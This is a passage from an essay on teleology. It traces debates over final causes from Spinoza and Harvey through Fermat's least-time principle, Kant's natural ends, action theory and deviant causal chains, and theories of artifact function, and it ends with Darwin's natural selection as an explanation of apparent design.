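Baruch Spinoza went much further in the appendix to Part 1 of his *Ethics* (1677). He begins by explaining why people believe in natural purposes. People, he says, are born ignorant of the causes of things but aware of their own wants, and they do everything for the sake of something they want. So they explain other people's actions by ends, and are satisfied once they know the end. They also find many things that serve their own ends, such as eyes for seeing, plants for food and the sun for light. Since they know they didn't make these things, they infer that someone made them for human use. When storms and diseases occur, they conclude that the gods are angry, and when these strike the pious and the wicked alike, they say divine judgments are beyond human understanding.

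This could all be true even if nature did have purposes, since people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. Spinoza's disproof relies on the earlier parts of the book, where he argues that everything follows from God's nature by necessity. The appendix adds several objections. One is that explanation by ends reverses the order of nature, because it treats "what is really a cause" as an effect, and the effect as a cause. Another is that it makes God imperfect, since to act for an end is to want something one lacks.

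Aristotle can answer the charge of reversal, because the adult that explains an embryo exists in the parent before the embryo does. The objection works better against people who think a thing's later usefulness brought it about. Spinoza directs his argument from God's perfection only at theologians, who distinguished between acting from need and acting to make other things resemble oneself. He replies that by their own account God did everything for his own sake.

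The appendix is best known for its example of a stone that falls from a roof and kills a passer-by. Someone claims that the stone fell in order to kill him, because so many circumstances could hardly have come together by chance. Spinoza answers that the wind was blowing and the man was walking that way. If asked why the wind was blowing just then, he can reply that the sea had begun to toss the day before, and if asked why the man was there, that a friend had invited him. The questioner will keep asking for causes until his opponent takes refuge in the will of God, "the sanctuary of ignorance". Spinoza calls this a new way of arguing, which reduces an opponent to ignorance instead of to absurdity.

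Spinoza is clearly right about the stone. Every event has more causes than anyone can list, so running out of answers is no evidence of a plan. But he treats the human body the same way, saying that people marvel at its structure and attribute it to a supernatural art only because they do not know its causes. Unlike a stone falling and killing a man, well-fitted organs recur in every generation, and a critic of purposes ought to explain that regularity. Spinoza offered only his confidence that a mechanical explanation existed. Darwin justified that confidence about organs almost two centuries later.

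### The valves in the veins

The most important biological discovery of the period, the circulation of the blood, did not clearly support either side. Since antiquity, anatomists had mostly followed Galen, who explained each part of the body by its contribution to the activities of the whole. William Harvey, an English physician, argued in *On the Motion of the Heart and Blood* (1628) that the heart drives the blood around the body in a circuit. If the heart pushes out half an ounce at each beat and beats a thousand times in half an hour, he reasoned, it moves 500 ounces in that time. This is far more than the body contains or food could replace, so the same blood must be coming back. He also tied a band around an arm to make the veins stand out, and showed that he could push the blood in them past a valve toward the heart but not away from it.

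According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporaries including Thomas Hobbes and Descartes saw Harvey's work on the circulation of the blood as a turning point away from final causes. Harvey relied on measurement and experiment, compared the swelling of the arteries to the inflation of a glove, and never claimed to have found the final cause of the circulation. Descartes accepted that the blood circulates but tried to explain the heart even more mechanically. He thought that its heat expanded the blood and forced it out, while Harvey correctly held that the heart contracts as a muscle does.

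But Harvey also called the motion of the blood circular in the sense that Aristotle had in mind when he compared the cycle of evaporation and rain to the circling of the heavens. Harvey had described the heart's chief function in lectures as early as 1616. According to the encyclopedia, recent commentators find a strong Aristotelian influence on him, though James Lennox thinks Harvey's comparisons of nature with art are sometimes closer to Plato's.

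Robert Boyle, the chemist, thought that Harvey's work showed how purpose and mechanism could go together. In his *Disquisition about the Final Causes of Natural Things* (1688), he recalls asking Harvey what had led him to the circulation. Harvey answered that he had noticed that the valves in the veins let blood pass toward the heart but not back, and had thought that nature would hardly have put so many valves there without a design. If Boyle remembered this accurately, asking what the valves were for helped produce the discovery, which is a counterexample to Bacon's charge that final causes are barren, at least in research. However, this is only Boyle's recollection late in life, published about thirty years after Harvey's death, and the published case for the circulation rests on evidence that someone could have collected for other reasons.

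Boyle agreed with Descartes that we cannot know all of God's purposes, but he thought we can know some of them. It would be odd, he thought, to doubt that eyes are for seeing. He considered the parts of animals much better evidence of design than the stars. He did not think that lifeless matter itself pursues ends, any more than the wheels of a clock do. He also repeated Bacon's warning that a naturalist must not let the search for final causes lead him to neglect efficient ones.

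So Boyle's way of reconciling mechanism with purpose depends on a designer. The valve works mechanically, and God made it to work that way, just as a clockmaker intends what the wheels do. This position is coherent, but it leaves a reader who doubts the designer with no reason to believe in the purpose.

### The quickest way into the water

In 1662 the mathematician Pierre de Fermat derived the law for how light bends when it passes from air into water, using an assumption that sounded much like a purpose. He assumed that light travels more slowly in water and takes the quickest path from its starting point to its destination. This was a difficulty for critics of final causes, whose case had seemed stronger in physics. The ancients had explained reflection similarly, by showing that light reflected from a flat mirror takes the shortest path that touches the mirror.

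Suppose a lamp is 1 m above a pool and a coin is 1 m below the surface, 1 m to the side. Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, which means that light takes 1.33 times as long to cover a meter there as in a vacuum. (Air is close enough to a vacuum to ignore the difference.) If the light crosses the surface x meters to the side of the lamp, Pythagoras's theorem gives its path length in air as √(1 + x²) and in water as √(1 + (1 − x)²). The travel time, expressed as the distance that light would cover in a vacuum, is therefore

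T(x) = √(1 + x²) + 1.33 √(1 + (1 − x)²).

A straight line crosses at x = 0.5 and takes 2.605. Crossing near x = 0.59 lengthens the path in air but shortens the slower path in water, which reduces the total to 2.599, a saving of only about 0.02 billionths of a second. Crossing at x = 0.75 is too far and takes 2.621.

At the quickest crossing point, a small shift in either direction makes no difference to the time, so the derivative of T is zero:

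x / √(1 + x²) = 1.33 (1 − x) / √(1 + (1 − x)²).

Each fraction is the horizontal side of a right triangle divided by its longest side, so it equals the sine of the angle between the light and the vertical. The equation therefore reduces to sin i = 1.33 sin r, where i is the angle in air and r the angle in water. Here the angles are about 30 and 22 degrees. The 1 m distances have dropped out, leaving the general law of refraction, now called Snell's law after the Dutch mathematician Willebrord Snell.

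Descartes had already published the same law, arguing that light passes more easily through denser materials. Fermat distrusted Descartes's reasoning and was surprised to reach the same result from the opposite assumption about speed. Because both assumptions led to the same law, the law alone could not show which was correct. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light is slower in water than in air, as Fermat had assumed.

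### Clerselier and Leibniz

In May 1662 Claude Clerselier, the editor of Descartes's letters, wrote to Fermat to object to Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest route. He called the principle "moral" and not physical, and said it could not cause any natural effect. Clerselier argued that nature acts by the forces in things, without forethought or choice. If a ray took the quickest route because it was the quickest, it would have to know where it was going and compare the alternatives. Fermat answered politely that he had never claimed to know nature's secrets and had only offered some help from geometry. He was content to leave physics to the Cartesians so long as he could keep his mathematical result.

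Clerselier's objection is the old worry about attributing a mind to something that has none, in this case light, where nobody wants to accept one. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted a mind but placed it in God. His *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) refers the reader back to Socrates in prison and mocks a historian who would explain a prince's capture of a fortress by the particles of gunpowder without mentioning the prince's plans. Leibniz held that everything in nature has a complete explanation by efficient causes and another by final causes. In his view, God chose the mechanical laws, so the mechanism always produces what is best.

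Leibniz also claimed that the way of final causes is often easier. He thought Descartes's mechanical derivation of the law of refraction was inferior to Fermat's, and he suspected that Descartes had learned the law from Snell's work. He guessed that Snell had found it by looking for the easiest path. Even if that guess is wrong, Fermat is a good enough example, because he found the right law and made the right assumption about light's speed without knowing what light is.

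In the 1740s the French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed that nature minimizes "action", which he defined as mass times speed times distance, and he offered this as evidence of God's wisdom. He still thought that light travels faster in water than in air, whereas Fermat had assumed that it travels slower. The path of least action under Maupertuis's assumption is the same as the path of least time under Fermat's. The two could therefore agree on the route light takes and disagree about which quantity nature minimizes, so it is unclear why either minimum should be evidence of purpose.

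### Neither quickest nor aimed

The idea of thrift fails anyway, because light does not always take the quickest path. Imagine a circular mirror with a radius of 1 m, with a lamp 0.5 m to the left of its center and a detector 0.5 m to the right. By symmetry, light from the lamp that strikes the top of the circle reflects into the detector, traveling 2.236 m. A path that touched the mirror 30 degrees to either side of the top would be shorter, at 2.189 m, but the light does not take it. Leibniz knew of such cases, and said in an unpublished essay that nature chooses the "most determined" path, even when that path is the longest. This saves the principle, but makes it much harder to see why a wise creator would care about it.

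The paths light actually takes all have a *stationary* travel time, meaning that a slight change in the path makes almost no difference to the time. In the pool, moving the crossing point 1 cm from its best position adds less than a tenth of a millimeter to the total, while moving it 1 cm from where the straight line crosses changes the total by about 1.4 mm. Wave theory explains why light follows these paths. Waves on neighboring paths near the stationary one take nearly the same time, so they arrive in step and reinforce each other, while waves on other paths mostly cancel.

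In 1690 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens explained this bending using only what happens at the water's surface, without referring to the coin or requiring light to compare routes. When a wavefront hits the water at a slant, one end enters first and slows down. While the end in the air advances 1 m, the end in the water advances about 0.75 m, which turns the front. These distances are sides of two right triangles that share the same stretch of water surface, and comparing the triangles gives sin i = 1.33 sin r again.

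The lamp also sends light in every direction, so some of it crosses the surface at x = 0.5, bends, and reaches a depth of 1 m at about x = 0.86, where it misses the coin. The coin is the destination only because we asked about the light that reaches it. I think this is a better reply to Leibniz than Clerselier's, because it explains why the light looks aimed.

The same holds in mechanics. The principle of least action, in the modern form William Rowan Hamilton gave it in the 1830s, concerns the difference between a system's kinetic and potential energy, added up over time. The actual motion between two given states makes this total stationary, though not always least. Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange had already shown how to turn such a condition on a whole path into an equation that holds at each moment. For a thrown ball, that equation is Newton's second law. Since the two descriptions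 are equivalent, a follower of Leibniz could still say that the one about the whole path is the deeper truth. But nothing in that description is good for the ball, and for Aristotle an end must be a good, not merely a last stage.

### Kant's tree

Purposes in organisms were harder to dismiss. Immanuel Kant discussed them in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), but he began with the kind of purpose that Spinoza had mocked, the usefulness of one thing to another. Spruces grow well in the sandy soil that a retreating sea leaves behind, but Kant argued that this does not justify saying that the sea withdrew for the sake of the spruces. A thing's usefulness to something else shows that it is an end of nature only if we already know that the other thing had to exist.

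Kant thought that an organism is different because its purposiveness is internal. He provisionally defined a *natural end* as a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. A tree, for example, produces other trees of its kind, as Aristotle said of humans. It also produces itself as an individual, by turning what it takes in into its own substance as it grows. And its parts maintain each other, since the tree produces its leaves but dies if it repeatedly loses them.

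Kant then makes the definition more precise, with two conditions:

1. The parts are possible only through their relation to the whole.
2. The parts produce one another, so that each is both cause and effect of the others' form.

A watch meets the first condition, because nobody can explain a gear's shape without referring to the watch. It fails the second, because one wheel moves another but does not make it, and a watch can't replace a missing part, repair itself or produce other watches. Kant says a machine has only the power to move, while an organism has a power to form. He concludes that we say far too little about organisms when we compare nature to a craftsman, since a craftsman stands outside the work. Strictly speaking, he adds, the organization of organisms is unlike any kind of causation we know.

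A whole can determine its parts in advance if someone has an idea of it and builds accordingly. Otherwise, according to Kant, human understanding works from parts to wholes. So when we meet something whose parts depend on the whole, we can make sense of it only as if an idea had guided its production. This is a limit of human understanding, and another kind of understanding might grasp the whole directly, without needing such an idea.

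### A rule for judging

For Kant, purpose is therefore a *regulative* principle, which guides inquiry, and not a *constitutive* one, which would state what actually produced the thing. He shows the difference with an apparent contradiction. The claims that mechanical laws produce all material things and that they cannot produce some of them cannot both be true. But Kant thinks we are entitled only to rules, and a person can follow both of the corresponding rules. One tells us to explain everything in nature mechanically as far as we can, and the other tells us to judge organisms by the idea of purpose as well.

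According to Kant, anatomists rely on the rule that nothing in a plant or an animal is in vain, and they can no more give it up than physicists can give up the assumption that nothing happens by chance. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar gland asks what it does for the animal and uses the answer to decide what mechanism to look for. A failed search does not refute the rule, because the rule is not a claim about the gland.

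That is convenient, but it also shields the rule from evidence, which is a reason to be wary of it. Kant also treated the limits of mechanism as firm, declaring it absurd for humans to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had ordered.

Kant did consider whether species have a common origin. An "archaeologist of nature" might suppose that the earth first gave birth to simpler creatures, and that these produced others better suited to their surroundings. Kant called this a daring adventure of reason and did not think it absurd, but he objected that the archaeologist would still have to credit the earth with an organization that already aimed at all these creatures, which would only postpone the explanation. This is a good objection to any theory that explains fit by earlier fit, but it fails if a process can produce fit where there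 was none, as Darwin later claimed selection does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that organisms resist mechanical explanation, but Hannah Ginsborg argues that this alone does not distinguish them from complicated artifacts, which resist it too. On this reading, growth, repair and reproduction lead us to attribute to organisms a natural purposiveness that artifacts lack. This fits the watch example and puts Kant closer to Aristotle than his talk of mere rules suggests.

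### The formative drive and the opossum

Biologists found Kant's position useful because it let them talk about purposes while looking for mechanisms. Kant praised the Göttingen naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, who had watched freshwater polyps regrow the parts he cut off and attributed the regrowth to a "formative drive" in organized matter. The historian Timothy Lenoir, in a 1982 book that the encyclopedia cites, describes a German tradition of "teleo-mechanists" who carried this approach into the nineteenth century. They treated an organism as both means and end, and within that framework investigated how far physics and chemistry could explain it.

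It is uncertain how Kantian they were. Robert Richards has argued that Kant and Blumenbach misunderstood each other, because Blumenbach thought the formative drive was a real cause at work in polyps, while Kant could accept it only as a way of thinking about them. Although this distinction is easy to state in philosophy, a naturalist studying how polyps regenerate has little reason to maintain it.

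In Paris the anatomist Georges Cuvier used a similar assumption to study fossils. He held that the parts of an animal must fit each other and its way of life, or the animal could not exist, and he cited Kant for the idea that the reason for each part lies in the whole. In 1804 he examined a small fossil skeleton in a block of gypsum from near Paris. From the jaw and other exposed parts he judged it to be a relative of the opossums, and predicted that the hidden pelvis would have the two extra bones that marsupials have. He then dug into the stone in front of witnesses and uncovered the two bones.

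The test was impressive, but it depended at least as much on Cuvier's knowledge of which bones occur together in living marsupials as on reasoning about what the bones are for. Cuvier did not believe that one species could turn into another, and he did not explain how an animal's parts had come to fit together.

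## The purposes of agents and of the things they make

Bacon exempted human action from his attack on final causes, and few critics of explanation by purpose have objected. People go to the barber to get a haircut, and cutlers grind knives to make them sharp. Philosophers still disagree about what makes such explanations true. Two people can take the same walk at the same hour, one for her health and the other to see a friend, and something must make each explanation true of only one of them.

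### The question "why?"

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) identified intentional actions as those to which the question "why?" applies, in the sense of a request for a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", presumably because it starts from a question that one person can ask another.

Some answers show that the question "Why?" does not apply. If you ask a man why he is standing on your hose and he says he didn't know he was, he isn't standing on it intentionally. The same goes for movements he can't help, such as the spasm people sometimes have as they drop off to sleep. But the question does apply when the answer is "for no particular reason", just as "how much money do you have on you?" applies when the answer is "none". Other answers give a cause and no reason, as when someone knocks a cup off the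 table because a noise startled him. Anscombe admits that the line between causes and reasons is not always sharp, since "I put it down because he told me to" could give either.

Not every reason is a purpose, either. A man who kills his brother's killer out of revenge is acting on something in the past. A purpose concerns the future, and purposes often come in chains. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water that someone has poisoned. He pumps the water to refill a house's supply, and he refills the supply to kill the people who live there. Each purpose in the chain is also a new description of the same action.

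So an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions. With a single blow, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his own father, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Anscombe then changes the story so that the man knows about the poison, but says he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. By her test he is not poisoning the household intentionally, because his answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone. This looks like too easy an escape, and Anscombe herself called it "obvious bosh" that people can settle their intentions by making a little speech to themselves. So something other than the man's answer must make it true that he is, or isn't, pumping in order to kill.

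### Having a reason and acting on it

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that this something is a cause. When he argued for this in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), many philosophers believed that reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even if Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, his decision was not a cause of his kneeling.

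One of their arguments, which A. I. Melden put forward in 1961, started from David Hume's view that causes and effects are logically independent. A driver's intention to signal a turn is not logically independent of the act of signaling intentionally, since without the intention there would be no such act, so Melden concluded that the intention can't cause the act. Davidson replied that the argument rests on confusing events with our descriptions of them. For example, a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun still causes sunburns.

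Davidson also argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. He called the desire and belief that explain an action its "primary reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but in fact goes for the haircut. Both reasons would justify the trip, so justification alone can't explain why only one of them is the reason he went. Davidson's answer is that only one of them caused him to go. In a passage quoted by Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, he says we explain an action by a reason only if "the agent performed the action because he had the reason".

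*Causalism* is the view that reasons explain actions by causing them. In a set of lecture notes, Speaks says he thinks Davidson's main argument for it is that there is no real alternative. If so, the strength of the argument depends on how weak the rival theories are. It still reversed the consensus, and causalism became the dominant theory.

Causalism also answers the worry about backward causation because Larry, like the man who walks for his health, has his desire and his belief before he sets out. Even if Gus has closed early, Larry still went there to get a haircut. Anscombe adds that a man can't be doing one thing in order that another will happen while admitting that the first would prevent the second. So the outcome has to be part of his thinking, but it need not take place.

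### The nervous climber

Davidson himself raised the most famous problem for his theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally.

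The link between a reason and its result can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman fired in order to kill and his shot led to the death, yet it would be odd to say that he killed his victim intentionally. Philosophers call such routes from a reason to a result *deviant causal chains*.

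The obvious fix is to require that the reason cause the action "in the right way". Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. That is a fair question, since Davidson had complained that theirs was obscure. In 1963 he claimed only to give necessary conditions for acting intentionally, and he doubted that anyone could turn them into a full definition.

The pigs are the easier case, because we can require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. The match can't be required to be exact, since few people who fire a gun plan which rib the bullet will hit. For the climber, Alfred Mele suggested that an intention must be the immediate cause of the movement, which leaves no room for an attack of nerves in between. Harry Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to look only at what happens before the movement, because what matters is whether the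 agent guides it as it happens. Someone who lets go on purpose would open his fingers wider if the rope stuck to his glove, and might not let go if he noticed that the rope was also fastened to his harness. The nervous climber's hand would not adjust in these ways.

Frankfurt's suggestion seems right about the climber. But guiding a movement toward a goal already sounds like having a purpose, so the theory may have assumed what it was supposed to explain. There is still no agreed solution. Scott Sehon argued in a 2016 book that the proposed solutions fail, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. George Wilson took the difficulty as a sign of "global breakdown" in the attempt to reduce purposes to causes.

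Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, replies that causalists can hold that our purposes cause our actions without reducing purpose to causation. Davidson seems to have accepted the causal claim but not the reduction. Deviant causal chains are mainly a problem for the reduction.

### Purposes without causes

Wilson and Sehon think that explanations by purpose are not causal. *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (Sehon 2008) summarizes the view that we explain behavior by citing the state of affairs toward which the agent was directing it. In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland discusses Sehon's example of Joan, who goes to the kitchen. If she goes to get wine, we explain her trip by citing a future state of affairs, in which she has the wine. This involves no backward causation because the explanation doesn't include a cause. For Sehon,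 it is a basic fact about Joan that she directs her trip toward the wine. Stoutland disagrees, and argues that many everyday explanations of action are causal, though in a different sense from those of physics.

Anyone who rejects causalism still has to say what makes the haircut Larry's reason. Guido Löhrer and Sehon answer by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it had it tasted bad, then she is eating it for her health. A causalist will say that this is how anyone finds a cause, by removing one factor at a time to see whether the effect disappears. Löhrer and Sehon insist that what Mary would have done depends on what she directs her eating toward, not on what caused it.

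Wilson relies on the content of the agent's intention. Someone who flips a switch to turn on a light intends that very movement to turn on the light. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, another set of lecture notes, interprets him as holding that this direct link between the intention and the movement makes a causal link unnecessary.

Mele attacked such proposals with the story of Norm, who intends to climb a ladder. Unknown to him, Martians have taken control of his body and move it up the ladder just as he intended, while he believes that he is climbing. Norm isn't climbing, and Mele thinks this is because his intention doesn't cause the movement. Sehon rejected the example and Mele has defended it. A lot depends on what the Martians would have done if Norm had changed his mind halfway up. If they would have brought him down, they are a sort of artificial limb, and it is no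 longer clear that he isn't climbing. If they would have kept going, he plainly isn't controlling the movement. Either way, we are asking whether the movement depends on his intention, as the causalists said we should.

Barry also argues that non-causal theories have deviant cases of their own, but his examples are weaker. In one, Andy, who wrongly thinks he is good at basketball, throws the ball wildly toward the hoop. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits the switch of a fan, which blows the ball in. Andy didn't score intentionally, even though he intended that very throw to score and it did. But Carl Ginet, one of Barry's targets, was only giving a condition for doing one thing *in order to* do another, and Andy did throw the ball in order to score.

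Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, concedes that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have answered Davidson, but offers a different argument for causalism. People very often do what they have reason to do, which is what we should expect if reasons cause actions, but looks like "a staggering coincidence" if they don't. Wilson had said it is a fundamental fact about agency that people do not even try to do things unless they have some objective in view. That may be true, but it restates the match between reasons and actions without explaining it.

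Löhrer (2006) saw the dispute as a stalemate in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*. Causalists had no good account of deviance, and their opponents had trouble with counterfactual situations. Capraru's argument should now favor the causalists, since it gives a reason to accept causes of action before anyone has worked out which causal chains are deviant.

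### The sundial

The dispute matters less for the things people make, because both sides agree that a maker's purpose can explain them. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) imagines someone pointing to the gnomon of a sundial, the part that casts the shadow, and asking why it is there. The answer is that it casts a shadow on the dial and so indicates the time. Taken literally, this explains the gnomon by one of its own effects. Cummins thinks the answer works because we assume somebody put the gnomon there on purpose, and the answer gives that person's reason. Strictly speaking, the gnomon is there because its maker believed it would cast a useful shadow. That belief would explain why it was there even if the maker had put it somewhere that never gets sun.

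Cummins then imagines a case with no maker, in which a large piece of stone fell from a collapsing ancient building and stuck in a mosaic of the zodiac. The rest of the room has vanished, so the stone now looks like the gnomon of a sundial, and local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Cummins allows that regular use may give a thing a function, as when someone always sharpens knives on a certain stone. But it is false that the fragment is there because it casts a shadow, since nobody put it there. Similarly, a hollow in a rock may have the function of holding holy water, although a glacier made the hollow.

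Cummins concludes from such cases that a function can explain why a thing is there only if the thing is an artifact or part of one. A heart's function therefore couldn't explain why the heart exists, and in Cummins's own theory it helps to explain what the larger system does instead. But the sundial case doesn't support so broad a conclusion. If the villagers propped the stone up after an earthquake because it told them the time, its usefulness would help to explain why it is still standing, though not how it got there. That explanation doesn't require a maker, only villagers who know what the stone is good for.

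### The switch that never worked

In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Larry Wright described a windshield-washer switch that leaves the factory defective and is never repaired. The switch never operates the washer, but operating the washer is still its function. Françoise Longy makes the same point about a broken coffee machine in *Function and Probability*. A theory on which a function is just something a thing can do cannot account for the idea that the machine is *supposed* to make coffee.

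Wright's case is awkward for his own general formula, under which a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why it is there. This switch has no such effect, but the carmaker installed it because switches of that type usually work, and expected this one to work too.

The simplest theory of artifacts generalizes from this and holds that an artifact's function is whatever its maker intended it to do. *Functions From Regulation* gives the example of a stapler, whose function is to staple paper. Something is wrong with the stapler if it won't, because somebody designed it for that. The theory also gives the right result for new inventions, which have a function before anyone has used them. It works less well for artifacts with a longer history of use.

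### Wallpaper cleaner and fishing boats

In the 1930s a company in Cincinnati sold a soft dough for cleaning soot off wallpaper. In the 1950s a nursery-school teacher, Kay Zufall, gave some of it to children to model with, and the company later sold it as a toy called Play-Doh. The maker's-intention theory handles this case fairly well. On this theory, the later tubs were toys because the company meant them as toys, while Zufall's tub contained wallpaper cleaner that children happened to be playing with. But if the company had never noticed, and nursery schools had kept buying the dough for decades after everyone else stopped, it would be unreasonable to insist that the dough was still really for cleaning wallpaper.

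It seems better to accept that "What is this for?" can be a question about design or about use, and that the two may have different answers. A defender of the theory could instead count users as makers, but that would change the theory, because anyone with a purpose for the thing would then be a maker.

Copying is a more serious problem. In 1908 the French philosopher Alain wrote that fishermen copy every boat from another boat. Bad boats sink after a voyage or two and nobody copies them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Suppose a curve in the hull keeps a boat steady, and a builder reproduces it only because his father's boats had it. He intends the boat to carry fishermen, but his only intention about the curve is to make it as usual, and the same is true of a decorative groove beside it. If the curve is for steadiness and the groove isn't, his intentions don't explain the difference.

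Roughly, Ruth Garrett Millikan's theory is that a copied thing has the function of doing whatever its predecessors did that helped to get them copied. She isn't analyzing what people mean by phrases like "in order to", so it is no objection that boatbuilders wouldn't put it this way. On her theory, the defective switch still has its function because its predecessors worked. But the first object of its kind has no predecessors, so Millikan needs a second clause, by which a thing can get a function from whatever produced it, including its maker's purpose.

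### Amulets

People make and use some objects for an effect the objects never have. The American philosopher Beth Preston calls such intended effects *phantom functions*. For example, people have worn amulets to ward off evil spirits for thousands of years, though no amulet has ever done so.

Amulets meant to ward off spirits are a problem for theories that rely on copying, because earlier amulets never warded off spirits and so nobody can have copied them for doing that. Perhaps people kept making amulets because they comforted the wearers. In that case an amulet's function is to comfort, which is not what its makers or wearers would say. On the maker's-intention theory, an amulet is for warding off spirits, even though it fails, because its maker meant it to do that.

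But that theory assigns functions too easily. If a man picks up a pebble, chips it a little and intends it to cure cancer, few people would agree that curing cancer is the pebble's function, or that the pebble is defective when the patient doesn't recover. So an intention alone is not enough to give a thing a function, though a history of successful copying isn't necessary either.

### Plans for using things

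The Dutch philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas base their theory of artifact functions on the *use plan*, a series of actions, some of them done with the object, that is meant to reach a goal. The use plan for a kettle is to fill it, heat it and pour. On this account, designers mainly work out use plans and communicate them to other people, and they make objects for carrying out those plans. An artifact's function is, roughly, the capacity that makes the plan work. To ascribe the function, a person must be able to justify the belief that the object has that capacity and that the plan will succeed because of it.

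The last condition rules out the pebble, because the man has no grounds for thinking that it cures anything. For the amulet, the answer depends on who is speaking. A villager who learned about amulets from people she had every reason to trust may be justified in saying that they are for warding off spirits, while a skeptical visitor is not. Some will think this a defect, but it fits the way the visitor would talk, since she would probably say only that the amulet is *supposed* to ward off spirits.

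The theory also accounts well for reuse. Zufall devised a new plan for an old product, which the company adopted and advertised. The people who tell time by the fallen stone have a use plan that they teach their children, though there was never a designer.

The use-plan account does worst on the boats. The plan for sailing a boat leaves out the curve of the hull, and nobody selected the curve for its effect or told anyone else about it. Houkes and Vermaas think accounts based on long-term reproduction are mostly wrong, but such an account works better here because it requires only that steadier boats came back more often and that builders copied the boats that came back.

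## How natural selection explains apparent design

The sea shapes Alain's fishing boats only because builders copy the ones that come back. Animals and plants reproduce, so a similar process could shape them without builders. Charles Darwin argued for such a process in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). His explanation replaced an argument he had admired as a student at Cambridge, from the English clergyman William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802).

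### Paley's watch

Paley imagines hitting his foot against a stone while crossing a heath. If asked how the stone got there, he could say that it might have lain there forever. He could not say that of a watch, because its parts fit together to tell the time and would not do so if they were shaped or arranged differently. He concludes that the watch must have had a maker, and argues that living things show the same signs of design. His main example is the eye, which he compares to a telescope. He points out that fish have rounder lenses than land animals because they need them to see under water.

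Paley anticipated the reply that a watch might make other watches. He thought this would only increase our admiration for its maker, because a line of watches, however long, doesn't explain why their parts fit together. This is a good objection to Aristotle's endless line of oaks. Paley also rejected Empedocles' theory, because we don't see new kinds of creatures being produced at random, and because if nature had once tried every kind, unicorns and mermaids should be among the survivors.

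Like Aristotle, Paley was choosing between design and luck, and luck is a terrible explanation of an eye.

### Four steps

Darwin's alternative has four parts:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from each other.
2. Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents in these differences.
3. Differential reproduction: some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves.
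4. Accumulation: the process repeats, so new variations arise in individuals that already have the earlier useful ones.

Darwin drew much of the third part from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to grow faster than their food supply. If more animals are born than can survive, even a slight advantage affects an animal's chance of surviving.

Suppose that 1% of a large population has a heritable variant, and that its carriers leave 1.01 offspring for every one that the others leave. Each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01. It starts at 1 to 99, so after *n* generations it is

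(1/99) × 1.01ⁿ.

When 99% of the population has the variant, the ratio is 99 to 1. So 1.01ⁿ must equal 99 × 99 = 9,801, which gives

n = ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 924.

A variant with a 1% reproductive advantage goes from 1% to 99% of a population in roughly 920 generations. Its share is only 2.7% after 100 generations and reaches half after about 460. For an insect that breeds once a year, the whole change takes less than a thousand years, even though nobody could tell which of two insects was better off by watching them.

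This calculation assumes that every offspring of a carrier inherits the variant, which is often not the case with sexual reproduction. A variant that has no effect in a single copy also spreads much more slowly while it is rare. Starting at 1% skips the period when the variant is most likely to be lost. A new mutation begins in one individual, and even with a 1% advantage it has only about a 2% chance of avoiding random loss. But the same mutation can occur many times in a large population.

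One round of selection only makes an existing variant common, so an eye requires many rounds. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long that would take. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells and changed its shape in steps of 1%, choosing a sequence in which every step sharpened the image. After 1,829 steps they had an eye with a lens, like a fish's. Assuming very weak selection, they estimated that this would take under 400,000 generations. Their model covers only the optics, not the nerves an animal needs to use a better image.

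### Neither luck nor foresight

Aristotle argued that animals' teeth suit their food too regularly for coincidence, and concluded that they grow for the sake of something. Natural selection offers another explanation. A mutation that makes teeth sharper arises regardless of whether the animal needs sharper teeth, so its first appearance is a coincidence. But if sharper teeth help animals eat and raise young, the next generation tends to contain more animals with them. Sharper teeth then spread because they are useful, so the regular fit between teeth and food is not a coincidence, and it doesn't require anything to foresee the benefit.

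Natural selection also removes the worry about backward causation. A kidney's owner had ancestors who survived to reproduce partly because their kidneys filtered their blood. That earlier filtering helps explain why the kidney is there, whereas the kidney's own filtering can't.

Selection requires only organisms that reproduce with small, heritable differences. It therefore also avoids Kant's objection that a common origin of species would require an organization already aimed at producing them. It can't explain where the first such organisms came from. Within that limit, *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) calls selection a mechanistic process that accounts for "end-directed structures and processes" in living things.

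### Darwin and Asa Gray

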